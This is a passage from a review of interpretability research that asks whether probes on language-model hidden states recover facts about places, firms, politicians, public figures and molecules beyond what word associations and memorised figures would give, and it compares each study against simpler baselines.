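Even with whole states held out, the probe could still score well by learning broad regional patterns, such as higher incomes in the Northeast, without distinguishing between counties in the same state. So Buckmann and colleagues compared the probe with the answers within each state that had at least 50 counties. For every variable they could check except population, the probe ranked the counties better than the answers did in most of these states. They could not check late mortgages because no state had enough counties with data.

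This rules out a probe that uses only the county's state, but the probe could still rely on word associations, such as mentions of farms near one county's name and tech firms near another's. Buckmann and colleagues did not run a baseline with static word embeddings, so their results do not show whether a language model was necessary.

The firm results also lack a baseline that predicts the industry average for each firm. Banks, software companies and supermarkets have very different costs relative to their revenue, so a probe that detected only a firm's industry could do fairly well on the cost-to-revenue ratio. The actual probe scored 0.60 on that ratio, and the baseline would show how much of this score depends on information more specific than industry.

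The models may also have recalled the figures, since all the data predate their 2023 training cutoffs. Buckmann and colleagues chose such data to test whether the models recalled exact figures, and for population the models often did. The probe's other predictions look less like recall. For late mortgages, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with the true rates, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.48. But imprecise recall of a published table, or recall of related figures such as income, could also produce rough estimates.

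Buckmann and colleagues also tried a generic prompt that gave only the entity and the year, such as "Orange County, California in 2019". For regions, the probe did better when the prompt also named the statistic, so naming the topic seems to bring out relevant information in the model. For firms, both prompts worked about equally well on most statistics, so much of what the probe used was already available from the name and year.

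### Filling gaps and estimating smaller areas

Buckmann and colleagues also tested whether hidden states improve estimates of missing economic data. They randomly deleted between 10% and 50% of the values of one, two or five statistics, then filled the gaps with three standard methods. They compared estimates based only on the remaining statistics with estimates that also used 25 principal components of the hidden states from the generic prompt. Adding the hidden states improved the estimates in all five datasets, and for US counties it cut the average error by 14%.

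This comparison is more informative than the one with the model's answers, because the baseline already includes statistics such as income and unemployment. The hidden states must contain something useful that those figures lack, but it could just be location. The deletions were random, so most of a county's neighbors kept their values, and a method that has a county's approximate location can estimate its rent from theirs. Adding true coordinates to the baseline would test this.

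The second application, which they call super-resolution, estimates figures for small areas from figures for large ones. They fitted a probe to the 51 US states and applied it to counties, using the same sentence at both levels. They did the same for two levels of German and EU regions. As a baseline, they gave each small area the value of the larger area containing it. The baseline worked well for many German statistics, but in the US it did worse than both the probe and the model's answers.

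The probe beat the answers on most statistics, even though it had only 51 training examples in the US and 38 in Germany. The clear failure was population, where its ranking was worse than random. Buckmann and colleagues do not explain this, but a possible reason is that population, unlike most of the other statistics, is a total. A state's unemployment rate is an average over its counties, so similar features could predict the rate at both levels. But a state can be populous because it has many counties, even if most of them are small. The ordinary probe scored 0.87 on county population, so the hidden states contain information about it, but the weights learned from states did not extract it.

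### Vectors from names and vectors from text

Most research on relations between firms starts from text about each firm instead of from its name. A vector made from the name alone contains only what the model learned in training, but one made from news articles also reflects their contents. Two chipmakers may therefore have similar vectors simply because the articles describe both as chipmakers.

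Removing a firm's name from the text does not cleanly separate these two sources. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested whether models could identify the company behind anonymized news from four candidates. Commercial models were right in 62–74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how often each candidate was in the news. The open model Laya was right in 32%. In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026), a model predicting which companies would later have to correct their accounts scored nearly as well with the firm's name alone as with the full transcript of its call with investors. A vector made from text can therefore also include information the model already had about the firm.

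### Rebuilding a firm from other firms' news

Gawronsky and Huang (2026), in *Who Are a Firm's Economic Peers?*, used news vectors to look for a network that no article describes. A diversified company may have no close equivalent, because one firm may resemble its software business and another its factories. They therefore looked for the mixture of other firms that best reproduces each company's news.

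They selected 100 large companies traded in the US, took 128 articles about each from 2018 to 2022, and turned every article into a vector with an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Each firm thus became a cloud of 128 points. To rebuild a target firm, they first paired each of its articles with one article from another firm, using every article once and keeping the average squared distance between pairs as small as possible. They repeated this for each of the 98 remaining candidates. They then looked for one set of weights that, applied to all the paired articles, came closest to the target's own:

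$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{128} \sum_{m=1}^{128} \Big\| x_m - \sum_j w_j \, y_{jm} \Big\|^2, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $x_m$ is the target's article *m*, $y_{jm}$ is firm *j*'s article paired with $x_m$, and $w_j$ is firm *j*'s weight. The target cannot be part of its own mixture.

In their three-firm example, the best mixture for firm A is 60% B and 40% C. Suppose each article is a single number and each firm has two articles. A's are at 4 and 9, B's at 0 and 5, and C's at 10 and 15. The closest pairing matches the lower articles with each other and the higher ones with each other. The mixture then gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9, which reproduces A exactly, although neither B nor C has an article at either position.

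The mixtures look sensible. The chipmaker AMD's five largest weights belong to firms in the chip business: Nvidia, Intel, Micron, Applied Materials and ASML. Together they make up less than half of the total. Honeywell's second-largest weight belongs to United Airlines, although 50 other firms are closer to Honeywell overall. Honeywell makes aircraft equipment, so airline news may cover a part of its business that news about its closest firms does not.

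### Testing the peers on stock returns

Gawronsky and Huang then asked whether these peers' share prices move together. Many shares rise and fall with the whole market, so they started with a model that accounts for six standard factors, including the market's return, company size and momentum. They then added the weighted average same-day return of each firm's peers. They did all the fitting on returns from 2018 to 2022 and tested the result on 815 trading days from January 2023 to April 2026.

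The score is the average logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to each firm's actual return. It was 0.0571 higher with the peers, which means the density was about 6% higher per firm and day. The score improved because the model better described which firms make unexpected moves together. The model is not forecasting whether shares will rise, because it receives the six factors' returns for the day it is scoring.

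The table gives the gain over the six-factor model for different ways of choosing peers.

| How the peers and weights were chosen | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, from all 128 articles | 0.0571 | 0.0496 to 0.0653 |
| Mixture, from each firm's average article | 0.0538 | 0.0460 to 0.0625 |
| Joint mentions in the news | 0.0504 | 0.0428 to 0.0586 |
| Same industry | 0.0321 | 0.0259 to 0.0390 |
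| Mixture, with an encoder trained only to 2017 | 0.0282 | 0.0249 to 0.0318 |
| Mixture's peers, all weighted equally | 0.0252 | 0.0218 to 0.0294 |
| Similarity of each pair of firms, tuned | 0.0160 | 0.0135 to 0.0191 |

Ranking firms by their similarity to the target gives less than a third of the gain from looking for a mixture of firms. Representing each firm by the full distribution of its articles adds little beyond using their average.

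The important comparison for the word-association view is with joint mentions. Gawronsky and Huang linked two firms if articles from at least two different years tagged them and no other companies. These counts need no language model, yet they delivered about 88% of the gain. The two methods pick up partly different relations, since joint mentions linked a firm to only 40% of its peers in the mixture, compared with 28% expected by chance. Using both networks together improved the score by 0.0043 over the mixture alone and by 0.0109 over joint mentions alone. The language model therefore adds a little information to this simple count. A richer baseline, such as static entity vectors, might close more of the gap.

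The result may also reflect look-ahead bias, because Qwen3-Embedding-8B came out after the news window and its training text may have contained later information about which firms belong together. Gawronsky and Huang repeated the test with a version of the language model ChronoBERT whose training text ends in December 2017. The gain fell by half to 0.0282, well below the gain from joint mentions.

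The lower score probably reflects a weaker encoder more than the loss of later knowledge. Gawronsky and Huang also tried ChronoBERT versions with cutoffs in each year up to 2024, in a simpler model without the six factors. The fit did not improve steadily with later cutoffs, and the 2017 and 2024 versions performed almost identically. They caution that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of leaked information, because each later version has also had more training.

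Past returns provide another benchmark. A standard statistical estimate of how the firms' returns moved together in 2018–2022 had a larger gain, 0.0898, but its interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.0903, so Gawronsky and Huang do not rank the two methods. Their network has the advantage of coming from news alone. By contrast, *Relational Probing* (Niu, Dolphin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network of relations from hidden states jointly with a model that predicts stock trends, so its links can reflect the price data as well as what the language model already represents.

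### How the press describes firms

In *Economic Representations*, Sarkar (2024) addressed look-ahead bias by training new models on old newspapers and saving a version for each year. Sarkar then adapted them to financial news, so that two articles about the same firm would get more similar vectors than articles about different firms. The data include 4.5 million articles about 11,287 firms from 1979 to 2022. A firm's vector for a year is an average of its articles' vectors, and the model that produces it was trained on financial news only up to the previous year.

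Firms with similar vectors had more closely correlated returns and were more likely to share a stock analyst. Sarkar also used ridge regression to predict several outcomes for firms not used in fitting. The table gives the average R² for the news vectors, standard data on industry and finances, and both together.

| Outcome | News vectors | Standard data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-to-book ratio | 26.0% | 19.3% | 32.9% |
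| Price-to-earnings ratio | 12.1% | 10.7% | 14.5% |
| Analysts' long-term growth forecasts | 19.7% | 25.7% | 30.1% |
| Annual stock return | 13.4% | 11.3% | 18.7% |

The analysis of returns explains them after the fact, because it uses changes in a firm's news over the same year as the return. Journalists also write about price changes, so the vectors might partly record the returns themselves. Sarkar argues against this, partly because the price changes explained by changes in the vectors were unrelated to those caused by commodity markets.

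Sarkar treats the vectors as a measure of how investors see a company, which may differ from the company itself. In 2021 the press described Tesla as "an internet-of-cars company", and by 2023 as "just an automaker". When a company's vector moved away from its historical average, it tended to move back, and the share price tended to follow. Sarkar concludes that some of these shifts were mistakes by the market. A probe that predicts valuations from such vectors may therefore be recovering investors' shared opinion of a company.

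### Grouping companies

Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024) worked with hidden states directly in *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list, here 131,072. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognizable. The team ran company descriptions from 27,888 annual reports through Llama 3.1 8B, added up each feature's activity over the whole description, and grouped companies with similar totals.

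Within these groups, monthly stock returns had an average correlation of 0.359, compared with 0.219 for groups from the best of three embedding models, 0.231 for official industry codes and 0.161 for all companies together. Molinari and colleagues chose the threshold for dividing companies into groups that maximized this correlation. When they instead set each year's threshold using only the previous five years, the correlation was slightly higher, at about 0.39, so tuning does not explain the advantage.

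The grouping method might, however, explain the difference in scores. The paper used one algorithm for the features and another for the embeddings, which produced between 10 and 49 groups of companies. The score gives every group equal weight regardless of size, which favors a method that can split off many small groups of near-identical companies. Running both kinds of vector through the same algorithm would show whether the hidden states contain more information about how companies are related.

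Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Is All the Information in the Price?*, tested every grouping with the same procedure and got a much less favorable result for text. They sorted the companies in the S&P 500 into 11 groups by embeddings of news headlines, by past returns, by official sector or at random. Each week they estimated how closely each stock followed the average return of each group. They then used these estimates to predict the stock's daily returns in the following week from the groups' returns on the same days. From 2022 to 2024, the typical error was 1.963 for the best groups based on past returns, 2.301 for the best headline groups, 2.333 for official sectors and 2.429 for random groups.

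Headlines thus improved on random groups by about 5%, and past returns by about 19%. Wang and colleagues write that all the headline groupings beat the official sectors, but by this measure three of the seven did slightly worse. They read the results as support for the idea that prices already reflect public information, and a later version of the paper is titled *When AI Adds No Signal*. The test doesn't support so broad a claim, because it compared headlines and prices as alternatives and never combined them. Past returns also have an advantage here because they directly record which stocks have moved together. The comparison with official sectors is a closer test of what the embeddings encode, and the best headline groups reduced the error by only 1.4% relative to those sectors.

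## The case from people and chemical substances

Facts are even harder to tell from opinions about people than about Sarkar's companies, because someone's ideology or personality is difficult to separate from their reputation. Laboratories can measure properties of chemical substances, but reference works print many of the measurements, so a model may have learned them from text.

The evidence in both areas is also thinner than for places. The main probing studies cover 552 politicians, 226 public figures and 50 chemical elements, compared with nearly 40,000 places, and they rely mostly on random splits. The exception is work on the year historical figures died, a plain fact that probes recovered well even for centuries missing from their training data.

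### Politicians and their votes

Political scientists measure the ideology of US lawmakers with DW-NOMINATE, a statistical method that places members who vote alike close together on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for these scores in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. They covered the 552 politicians with scores for the Congress of 2019–2021, including the president. They asked each model for a statement by each politician and started the answer with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". They then fitted a ridge probe to each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, using a random half of the politicians, and tested it on the other half.

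The best head's rank correlation with the true scores was about 0.85 in each model, and averaging the 32 best heads raised it to between 0.86 and 0.89. Choosing the best of 1,024 heads inflates the correlation only slightly, since the best head reached about 0.15 when Kim and colleagues shuffled the lawmakers' scores.

Party could account for much of this. If the two parties were equal in size and every Republican scored higher than every Democrat, which was close to the truth in 2019, a label giving only the party would have a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the true scores, as high as the probes'.

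The probes still seem to detect more than party. A probe gives each lawmaker a slightly different number, so one that detected only party would put the members of each party in random order. That would lower its rank correlation to 0.75. If a probe separates the parties perfectly and has a rank correlation of *r* within each party, its overall rank correlation is

$$0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

A score of 0.87 therefore implies an *r* of about 0.5. Measuring the correlation within each party would be a more direct check. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), a thesis that extends the experiment, lists analyses that control for party as future work.

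Nourji repeated the test on two newer models, earlier Congresses and the European Parliament. The table gives the best head's rank correlation. For the last row, Nourji asked the model to spell the lawmaker's name backward and did not mention politics.

| Politicians | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, 1999–2005 (three Congresses) | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
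| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US Congress, 2019–2021, name spelled backward | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The backward-spelling prompt comes closest to testing only the name, and its scores are roughly what a probe would get from party alone. Finer differences between lawmakers seem to emerge mainly when the prompt is about politics. Similarly, Buckmann and colleagues' probes predicted regional statistics better when the prompt named the statistic.

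American lawmakers from the same years scored about 0.8 or higher, so the age of the texts does not explain the drop for the European Parliament. Nourji suggests several other causes but does not separate their effects. The 695 European members came from 15 countries, English texts probably mention them less often, and their left–right scale may not match the American one.

### Votes or reputation?

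A voting record is a fact about what a lawmaker did, but journalists constantly describe lawmakers as liberal or conservative. DW-NOMINATE scores are also public, so the models may have read them. To test whether the models were recalling the scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without refitting them, to 400 American news outlets, which have no such scores because they do not vote in Congress. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72–0.80 with analysts' ratings of the outlets' political slant. For 411 political parties outside the US, the correlation in Llama-2 was only 0.53. It was above 0.84 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, though a single country has few parties to rank, and it was negative in some other countries.

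The models' answers contain similar information. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) had a chat model compare senators in pairs and used the results to place them on a political scale, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The scale correlated strongly with existing measures but filled some gaps in them. The researchers took this as a sign that the model combines many sources instead of repeating a published score.

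Kim and colleagues also changed what the models wrote. As a model wrote about subjects such as immigration and abortion, they pushed its most predictive heads along the directions the probes had found. Pushing in the conservative direction made the text more conservative, and the correlation between the size of the push and the slant of the text was 0.61 in Llama-2 and about 0.4 in the other two models. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang tried this kind of steering on other political tasks. According to Nourji, it generalized to detecting bias but not to simulating voters' preferences.

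Recall of exact scores therefore cannot explain all the results, but word association still can. The same direction ranks lawmakers and controls the slant of ordinary political writing, as one would expect if a model represents a lawmaker partly by the kind of political language that surrounds their name.

### What the public thinks of famous people

In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) predicted people's opinions of public figures. They had 600 people rate celebrities, politicians and others on likability and five personality traits, and kept the 226 figures whom at least ten raters recognized. For each name, they obtained a vector of 12,288 numbers from GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. They fitted ridge regressions to predict the ratings from these vectors, using 20-fold cross-validation so that each prediction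 came from a regression fitted to other figures.

The predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.70–0.80, or 0.78–0.88 after correcting for noise in the ratings. A single rater's judgments correlated with the average at only 0.56–0.66. Much of the predictions' accuracy could reflect popularity, since ratings of agreeableness correlated with likability at 0.89. When Cao and Kosinski removed what likability and demographics could explain, the corrected correlations fell to 0.53–0.70. Profession may explain some of the remaining correlation, since the people with the highest predicted openness were mostly artists and those with the lowest were mostly autocrats and conservative politicians.

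Cao and Kosinski also applied the regressions to 525 adjectives. "Alcoholic" ranked third from the bottom for conscientiousness, even though the raters' questionnaire never mentioned alcohol. A regression fitted only to names can sort adjectives this sensibly because a person's vector closely follows the words people use to describe them. Cao and Kosinski mention earlier work that recovered perceived warmth and competence from word2vec, so recovering such judgments does not require a large language model.

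In a second study, *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (2024), Cao and Kosinski asked ChatGPT-4 how far most people would agree that a figure was, for example, extraverted and enthusiastic. Its answers correlated with the same ratings at 0.76–0.87, about as high as the regressions achieved, even though it had no labeled examples. For late mortgage payments, by contrast, a probe found much more than the model's answers showed. Cao and Kosinski suggest that the model may be repeating common pairings, such as "Trump" with "extraverted", but leave open whether it also reproduces some of the processes behind human judgment.

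Neither study measured anyone's actual personality. Public opinion of a famous person influences what people write about them, and it also comes partly from reading what others have written. These results are therefore weak evidence that models encode anything about people beyond what texts say about them.

### Predicting materials from old abstracts

The best-known result for substances comes from *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 3.3 million scientific abstracts, kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials, and used word2vec to give each word a vector of 200 numbers, without explicitly supplying any chemical knowledge. When they reduced the vectors for the elements to two dimensions, families such as the alkali metals and the noble gases formed clusters, and the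 overall layout resembled the periodic table.

The element vectors also helped a small neural network predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Its average error on a set of about 10,000 compounds was 0.056 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.1 in an earlier study that used features designed by hand. But when *How many dimensions does chemical identity need?* (2026) compared fifteen published sets of element vectors on formation energy, vectors of this kind, learned from scientific literature, did worst. One set, from a language model for materials science, performed close to random. However, the comparison reduced every set to a few dimensions, which disadvantages vectors that spread chemical information over many.

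Tshitoyan and colleagues made a more striking claim about thermoelectrics, materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. They ranked materials by how closely their vectors aligned with the vector for "thermoelectric". They then excluded every material that had appeared in an abstract with that word or a related term, and took the highest-ranked of the rest as their predictions. One was CsAgGa₂Se₄, which had strong links to words also associated with known thermoelectrics, such as "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic".

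To test whether the method could have predicted past discoveries, they made 18 collections of abstracts, each ending before a different year from 2001 to 2018. They trained separate vectors on each collection, listed the top 50 predictions and checked which ones later abstracts reported as thermoelectrics. Within five years, a listed material was on average eight times as likely to be reported as a random unstudied material. It was three times as likely as a random material with a calculated band gap, which is a fairer comparison because most thermoelectrics have one.

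The top five predictions based on abstracts from before 2009 included CuGaTe₂, which researchers first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and which was one of the best thermoelectrics known by 2019. Researchers suggested two more of the five as good thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the cutoff. The last two contain expensive or toxic elements, and nobody had studied them as thermoelectrics by 2019.

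Each set of vectors came only from earlier abstracts, so later results could not leak into it. Some language models are now trained chronologically for the same reason. However, the test counted a prediction as correct if scientists later studied the material, even if the material performed poorly, so the vectors may have partly predicted what scientists would find interesting. Also, of the first 150 materials predicted from the full collection of abstracts, 48 had already been studied as thermoelectrics in papers outside it. Some of the successful predictions in the dated tests may therefore have been of materials that scientists had already studied.

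As a separate check, physical calculations gave the ten highest-ranked candidates with available data an average power factor, a measure of electrical performance, 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics and 3.6 times that of all candidates. The study lacks a baseline that picks materials by their chemical resemblance to known thermoelectrics. Tshitoyan and colleagues partly address this gap by reporting that several promising predictions did not belong to any well-known class of thermoelectrics.

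The result comes closer than anything else in this area to predicting facts that nobody knew when the text was written. But word2vec uses only word associations, so the result shows how much information those associations contain and doesn't show whether language models add to it.

### The periodic table inside Llama

Language models also group the elements sensibly. *Element2Vec* (2025) used one to turn the elements' Wikipedia pages into vectors and recovered periodic trends. But those pages describe the elements' properties, so the vectors could just summarize the text. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, instead gave Llama models short prompts about the first 50 elements, such as "The atomic number of Mg is", in 11 wordings.

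In the early and middle layers, a probe could predict an element's group (its column in the periodic table) equally well whether the prompt asked about the group or the atomic number. In later layers, the probe did much worse when the prompt asked about the atomic number. The model apparently retrieves several related facts about an element, then narrows them down to those useful for predicting the next word. Star positions similarly became harder to predict when the prompt was about something else.

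Lei and Cooper then asked how the elements are arranged. Neon has atomic number 10 and sodium 11, but they are at opposite edges of the printed table. A spiral avoids this break by turning the groups into angles around a circle and the atomic number into height:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi g}{18},\ \sin\frac{2\pi g}{18},\ r\right)$$

Here *g* is the group and *r* is the atomic number. To test this layout in Llama 3.1 70B, they fitted a linear map between the elements' hidden states and their positions on the spiral. They calculated a target element's expected hidden state from its position and the other elements' hidden states. They then inserted the calculated state at layer 20 in a prompt that asked for the atomic number without naming an element, and checked the model's answer. They repeated the procedure with other layouts.

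| Layout | Answers within 2 of the true number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral that widens with atomic number | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral | 70% | 0.76 |
| Grid of atomic number, group and period (row) | 48% | 0.81 |
| Straight line by atomic number | 38% | 0.89 |
| Spiral with the angles shuffled | 20% | 0.64 |
| Line with the atomic numbers shuffled | 10% | 0.01 |
| Widening spiral, with plain numbers instead of elements | 48% | −0.49 |

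The intervention clearly affects the answers, and shuffling the layout makes them much worse. The evidence for a spiral is weaker. Spirals gave the most answers close to the right number, but the straight line had the highest R², so the ranking depends on the measure. The last row tests plain numbers, which have no chemical groups, yet the widening spiral still put nearly half the answers within 2 of the right number, a larger share than the line did for real elements. Part of the spiral's success may therefore come from how the model represents numbers.

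Lei and Cooper chose facts that they were confident the model had learned, and the periodic table appears in many texts. Their results describe how a model organizes facts it has read and do not show that it inferred any. With only 50 elements, each one accounts for two percentage points in the results table.

### Names and structure strings

How much a text reveals about a molecule depends heavily on how the molecule is written. The name "alanine" gives almost no information about the structure of this amino acid. In SMILES, a standard notation for molecules, alanine is written CC(N)C(=O)O. Each letter is an atom, the equals sign is a double bond, the parentheses mark branches, and the hydrogen atoms are implied. Without any understanding of chemistry, a program can count three carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens, multiply each count by the atom's weight, and get 82 of alanine's molecular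 weight of 89. The implied hydrogens account for the rest.

A probe that predicts molecular weight from a SMILES string may therefore need little more than a count of letters. Tests of other properties that depend on structure have the same weakness, because the prompt already contains the structure. Predicting a property from a name such as "alanine" would be stronger evidence, since the model would have to have learned the structure or the property in training.

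Even an untrained network can pass some of these tests. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026), which tests models for 78 parts of molecules, cites earlier work by Akhondzadeh and colleagues in which networks with random weights encoded such parts well. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) found another sign that the spelling of a molecule matters. A molecule can have several correct SMILES strings, and an unusual but correct one disturbed the models' internal representations more than an invalid string did, largely through features that track position in the string.

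Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, compared nine ways of writing molecules across 16 language models. They calculated the correct answers with chemistry software, so the models were unlikely to have read them. For LogP, an estimate of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water, systematic chemical names were best or tied for best in all 16 models. But a systematic name describes the molecule's structure. Alanine's, (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid, specifies a three-carbon acid with an amino group on the second carbon. None of the nine formats was a common name such as "alanine", so the study did not test the equivalent of finding a latitude from "Lyon".

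Raja and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations with linear probes and other measurements. The results indicated that the models encode the formats differently, and the hidden states clustered by format. A model that converted every format into a single representation should produce similar hidden states for the same molecule across formats.

The evidence for molecules therefore does not include the test that is routine for places. A comparable study would run the common names of thousands of molecules through a model, probe for measured properties, hold out whole chemical families, and compare the results with those from static word embeddings.

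Such a study would also have to account for recall. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (*Molecular Déjà Vu*, 2026) asked 22 leading models for the properties of molecules in 12 datasets, giving each molecule as a SMILES string. A good chemist might estimate the first digit of a measured value, but the third is usually smaller than the measurement error. They therefore checked how often a model that got the first digit right also got the second and third, and compared this with the best a guesser could do knowing only which values are common in the dataset.

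At a moderate reasoning setting, 89 of the 264 combinations of model and dataset showed significant recall, compared with 47 when the models reasoned as little as possible. Most of the recall was in five datasets, including those for solubilities, toxic doses and boiling points. On one dataset, a model's typical error was 0.02 kilocalories per mole, far below the assumed uncertainty of 0.6 for most of the measurements. Recall was strongest for datasets whose molecules appear in many documents, while the number of documents containing a dataset's own column headings made little difference. The models may therefore have learned many of the values from handbooks and articles, which would be harder to remove from the training text than a dataset file.

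## The case that word associations are enough

Word associations like those used to identify promising thermoelectrics from old abstracts might also explain most of what probes find in language models. Barenholtz tested this explanation by repeating two of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments with static vectors in place of hidden states. Researchers had already been recovering geography from word statistics for more than a decade.

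### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) mapped 50 large US cities using three- to five-million-word samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s. They counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph and compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word. Two cities that appeared in similar contexts could then get similar numbers, even if no paragraph mentioned both. They then arranged the cities in two dimensions so that the distances between them matched these similarities as closely as possible.

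These layouts were built without coordinates, yet their correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. How often a newspaper mentioned a city also correlated with the city's population, at between 0.61 and 0.85. Students in Memphis who marked the cities from memory located them more accurately, with correlations above 0.8 for both latitude and longitude.

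Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, which could make two cities in Tennessee look related for a trivial reason. So Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often city names appeared within a few words of each other in a collection of a trillion words, and got a correlation of 0.32. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Jones found that traditional models of word association reproduce a map only if the city names appear together, although a different kind of model did not need this.

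Distances between cities stay the same if north and south are swapped, so the method behind these maps could not determine which way was north. Gatti (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, noted this limitation and argued from new evidence that forming a geographical map does not strictly require any spatial computation.

A probe's labels supply the missing compass directions. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) fitted regressions to word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities, then predicted facts about places left out of the fit. Their score is the typical gap between a country's predicted and true rank, as a share of the number of countries ranked.

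| Property of a country | Word2vec | Predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 7% | 30% |
| GDP per person | 11% | 27% |
| Fertility rate | 12% | 24% |
| Telephone calling code | 12% | 27% |
| Total GDP | 22% | 34% |
| Numeric ISO country code | 26% | 23% |

The regressions did well on properties that affect how people write about a country. Wealth per person affects this more than the total size of the economy does. Calling codes look arbitrary but follow regions, whereas ISO codes are roughly alphabetical, and word2vec predicted them less accurately than a baseline that always guessed the mean. For cities, the distances between predicted positions correlated with the true distances at 0.88.

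*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) made the first direct comparison with language models, predicting the coordinates of 3,527 cities from word2vec and from five language models of that time. Compared with shuffled labels, a linear probe on word2vec cut the average error in kilometers by 50%. The larger of two BERT models did slightly better, at 56%, and the other four models did worse, at 36–47%. When the probe was a small neural network, word2vec beat all five. Average errors were generally 2,500 to 5,000 kilometers, so none of the probes produced a precise map.

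Gurnee and Tegmark found this literature unconvincing. They objected that the word-vector studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, and that the largest model in the 2021 comparison had just 345 million parameters. The objection about model size is fair, but the one about coverage does not apply to Gupta and colleagues, who used 1,645 cities and found a correlation of 0.88. Gurnee and Tegmark also did not test static vectors on their own data, so it remained unclear how much of their result depended on using a large language model.

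### The same names without a language model

Barenholtz filled this gap for world places and historical figures by replacing the hidden state with the average of the static vectors for the words in each name, while keeping the same names, probe and split into training and test entities. With three standard sets of vectors, R² was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, compared with published Llama-2 scores of 0.88–0.91 and 0.79–0.84.

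So static vectors account for more than half of the original scores, but a large gap remains. Barenholtz ruled out two simple explanations for it. One is that hidden states are larger, with 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B compared with 300 in a static vector, but cutting the hidden states to 300 principal components lowered R² by no more than 0.02. The other is that the model merely combines the tokens in a name. Averaging Llama's input vectors for those tokens, before any layer had processed them, gave scores of 0.52–0.60, about the same as the static vectors.

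The layers could be helping partly by working out which entity a name refers to. Static entity vectors make that step unnecessary. The table compares these vectors with the alternatives on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector.

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
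| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Both Wikipedia2Vec rows come from the same text and training, so the difference between them shows how much it helps to know which entity the name means. The entity vectors' R² equals Pythia's on coordinates and is higher on year of death. It is 0.11 lower than Llama-2's on coordinates, but on year of death the difference is too small to tell from chance. Entities that have a vector are easier for every method than those that don't, and Llama-2's R² was only about 0.70 on places without one.

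### How a country label can score 0.96

Barenholtz also argues that much of Llama-2's remaining advantage comes from putting places in the right country, which does not require a map. In an invented example, two countries have three test towns each, and three predictors estimate the towns' latitudes.

| Town | True latitude | Country label only | Backward order | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
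| Arvik (north) | 62° | 60° | 59° | 57° |
| Bresk (north) | 60° | 60° | 60° | 55° |
| Colm (north) | 58° | 60° | 61° | 53° |
| Dorra (south) | 42° | 40° | 39° | 47° |
| Essel (south) | 40° | 40° | 40° | 45° |
| Fenna (south) | 38° | 40° | 41° | 43° |
| **R²** | | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| **Within-country correlation** | | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The first predictor uses only the average latitude of each country's training towns, and it has the highest R². The second reverses the order of the towns within each country and still scores 0.94. The third gets the order and spacing right within each country but places the two countries too close together, so it scores lowest. R² depends mostly on getting the countries right because most of the variance is between them. Subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating the remainders, measures order within countries,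 as in the last row.

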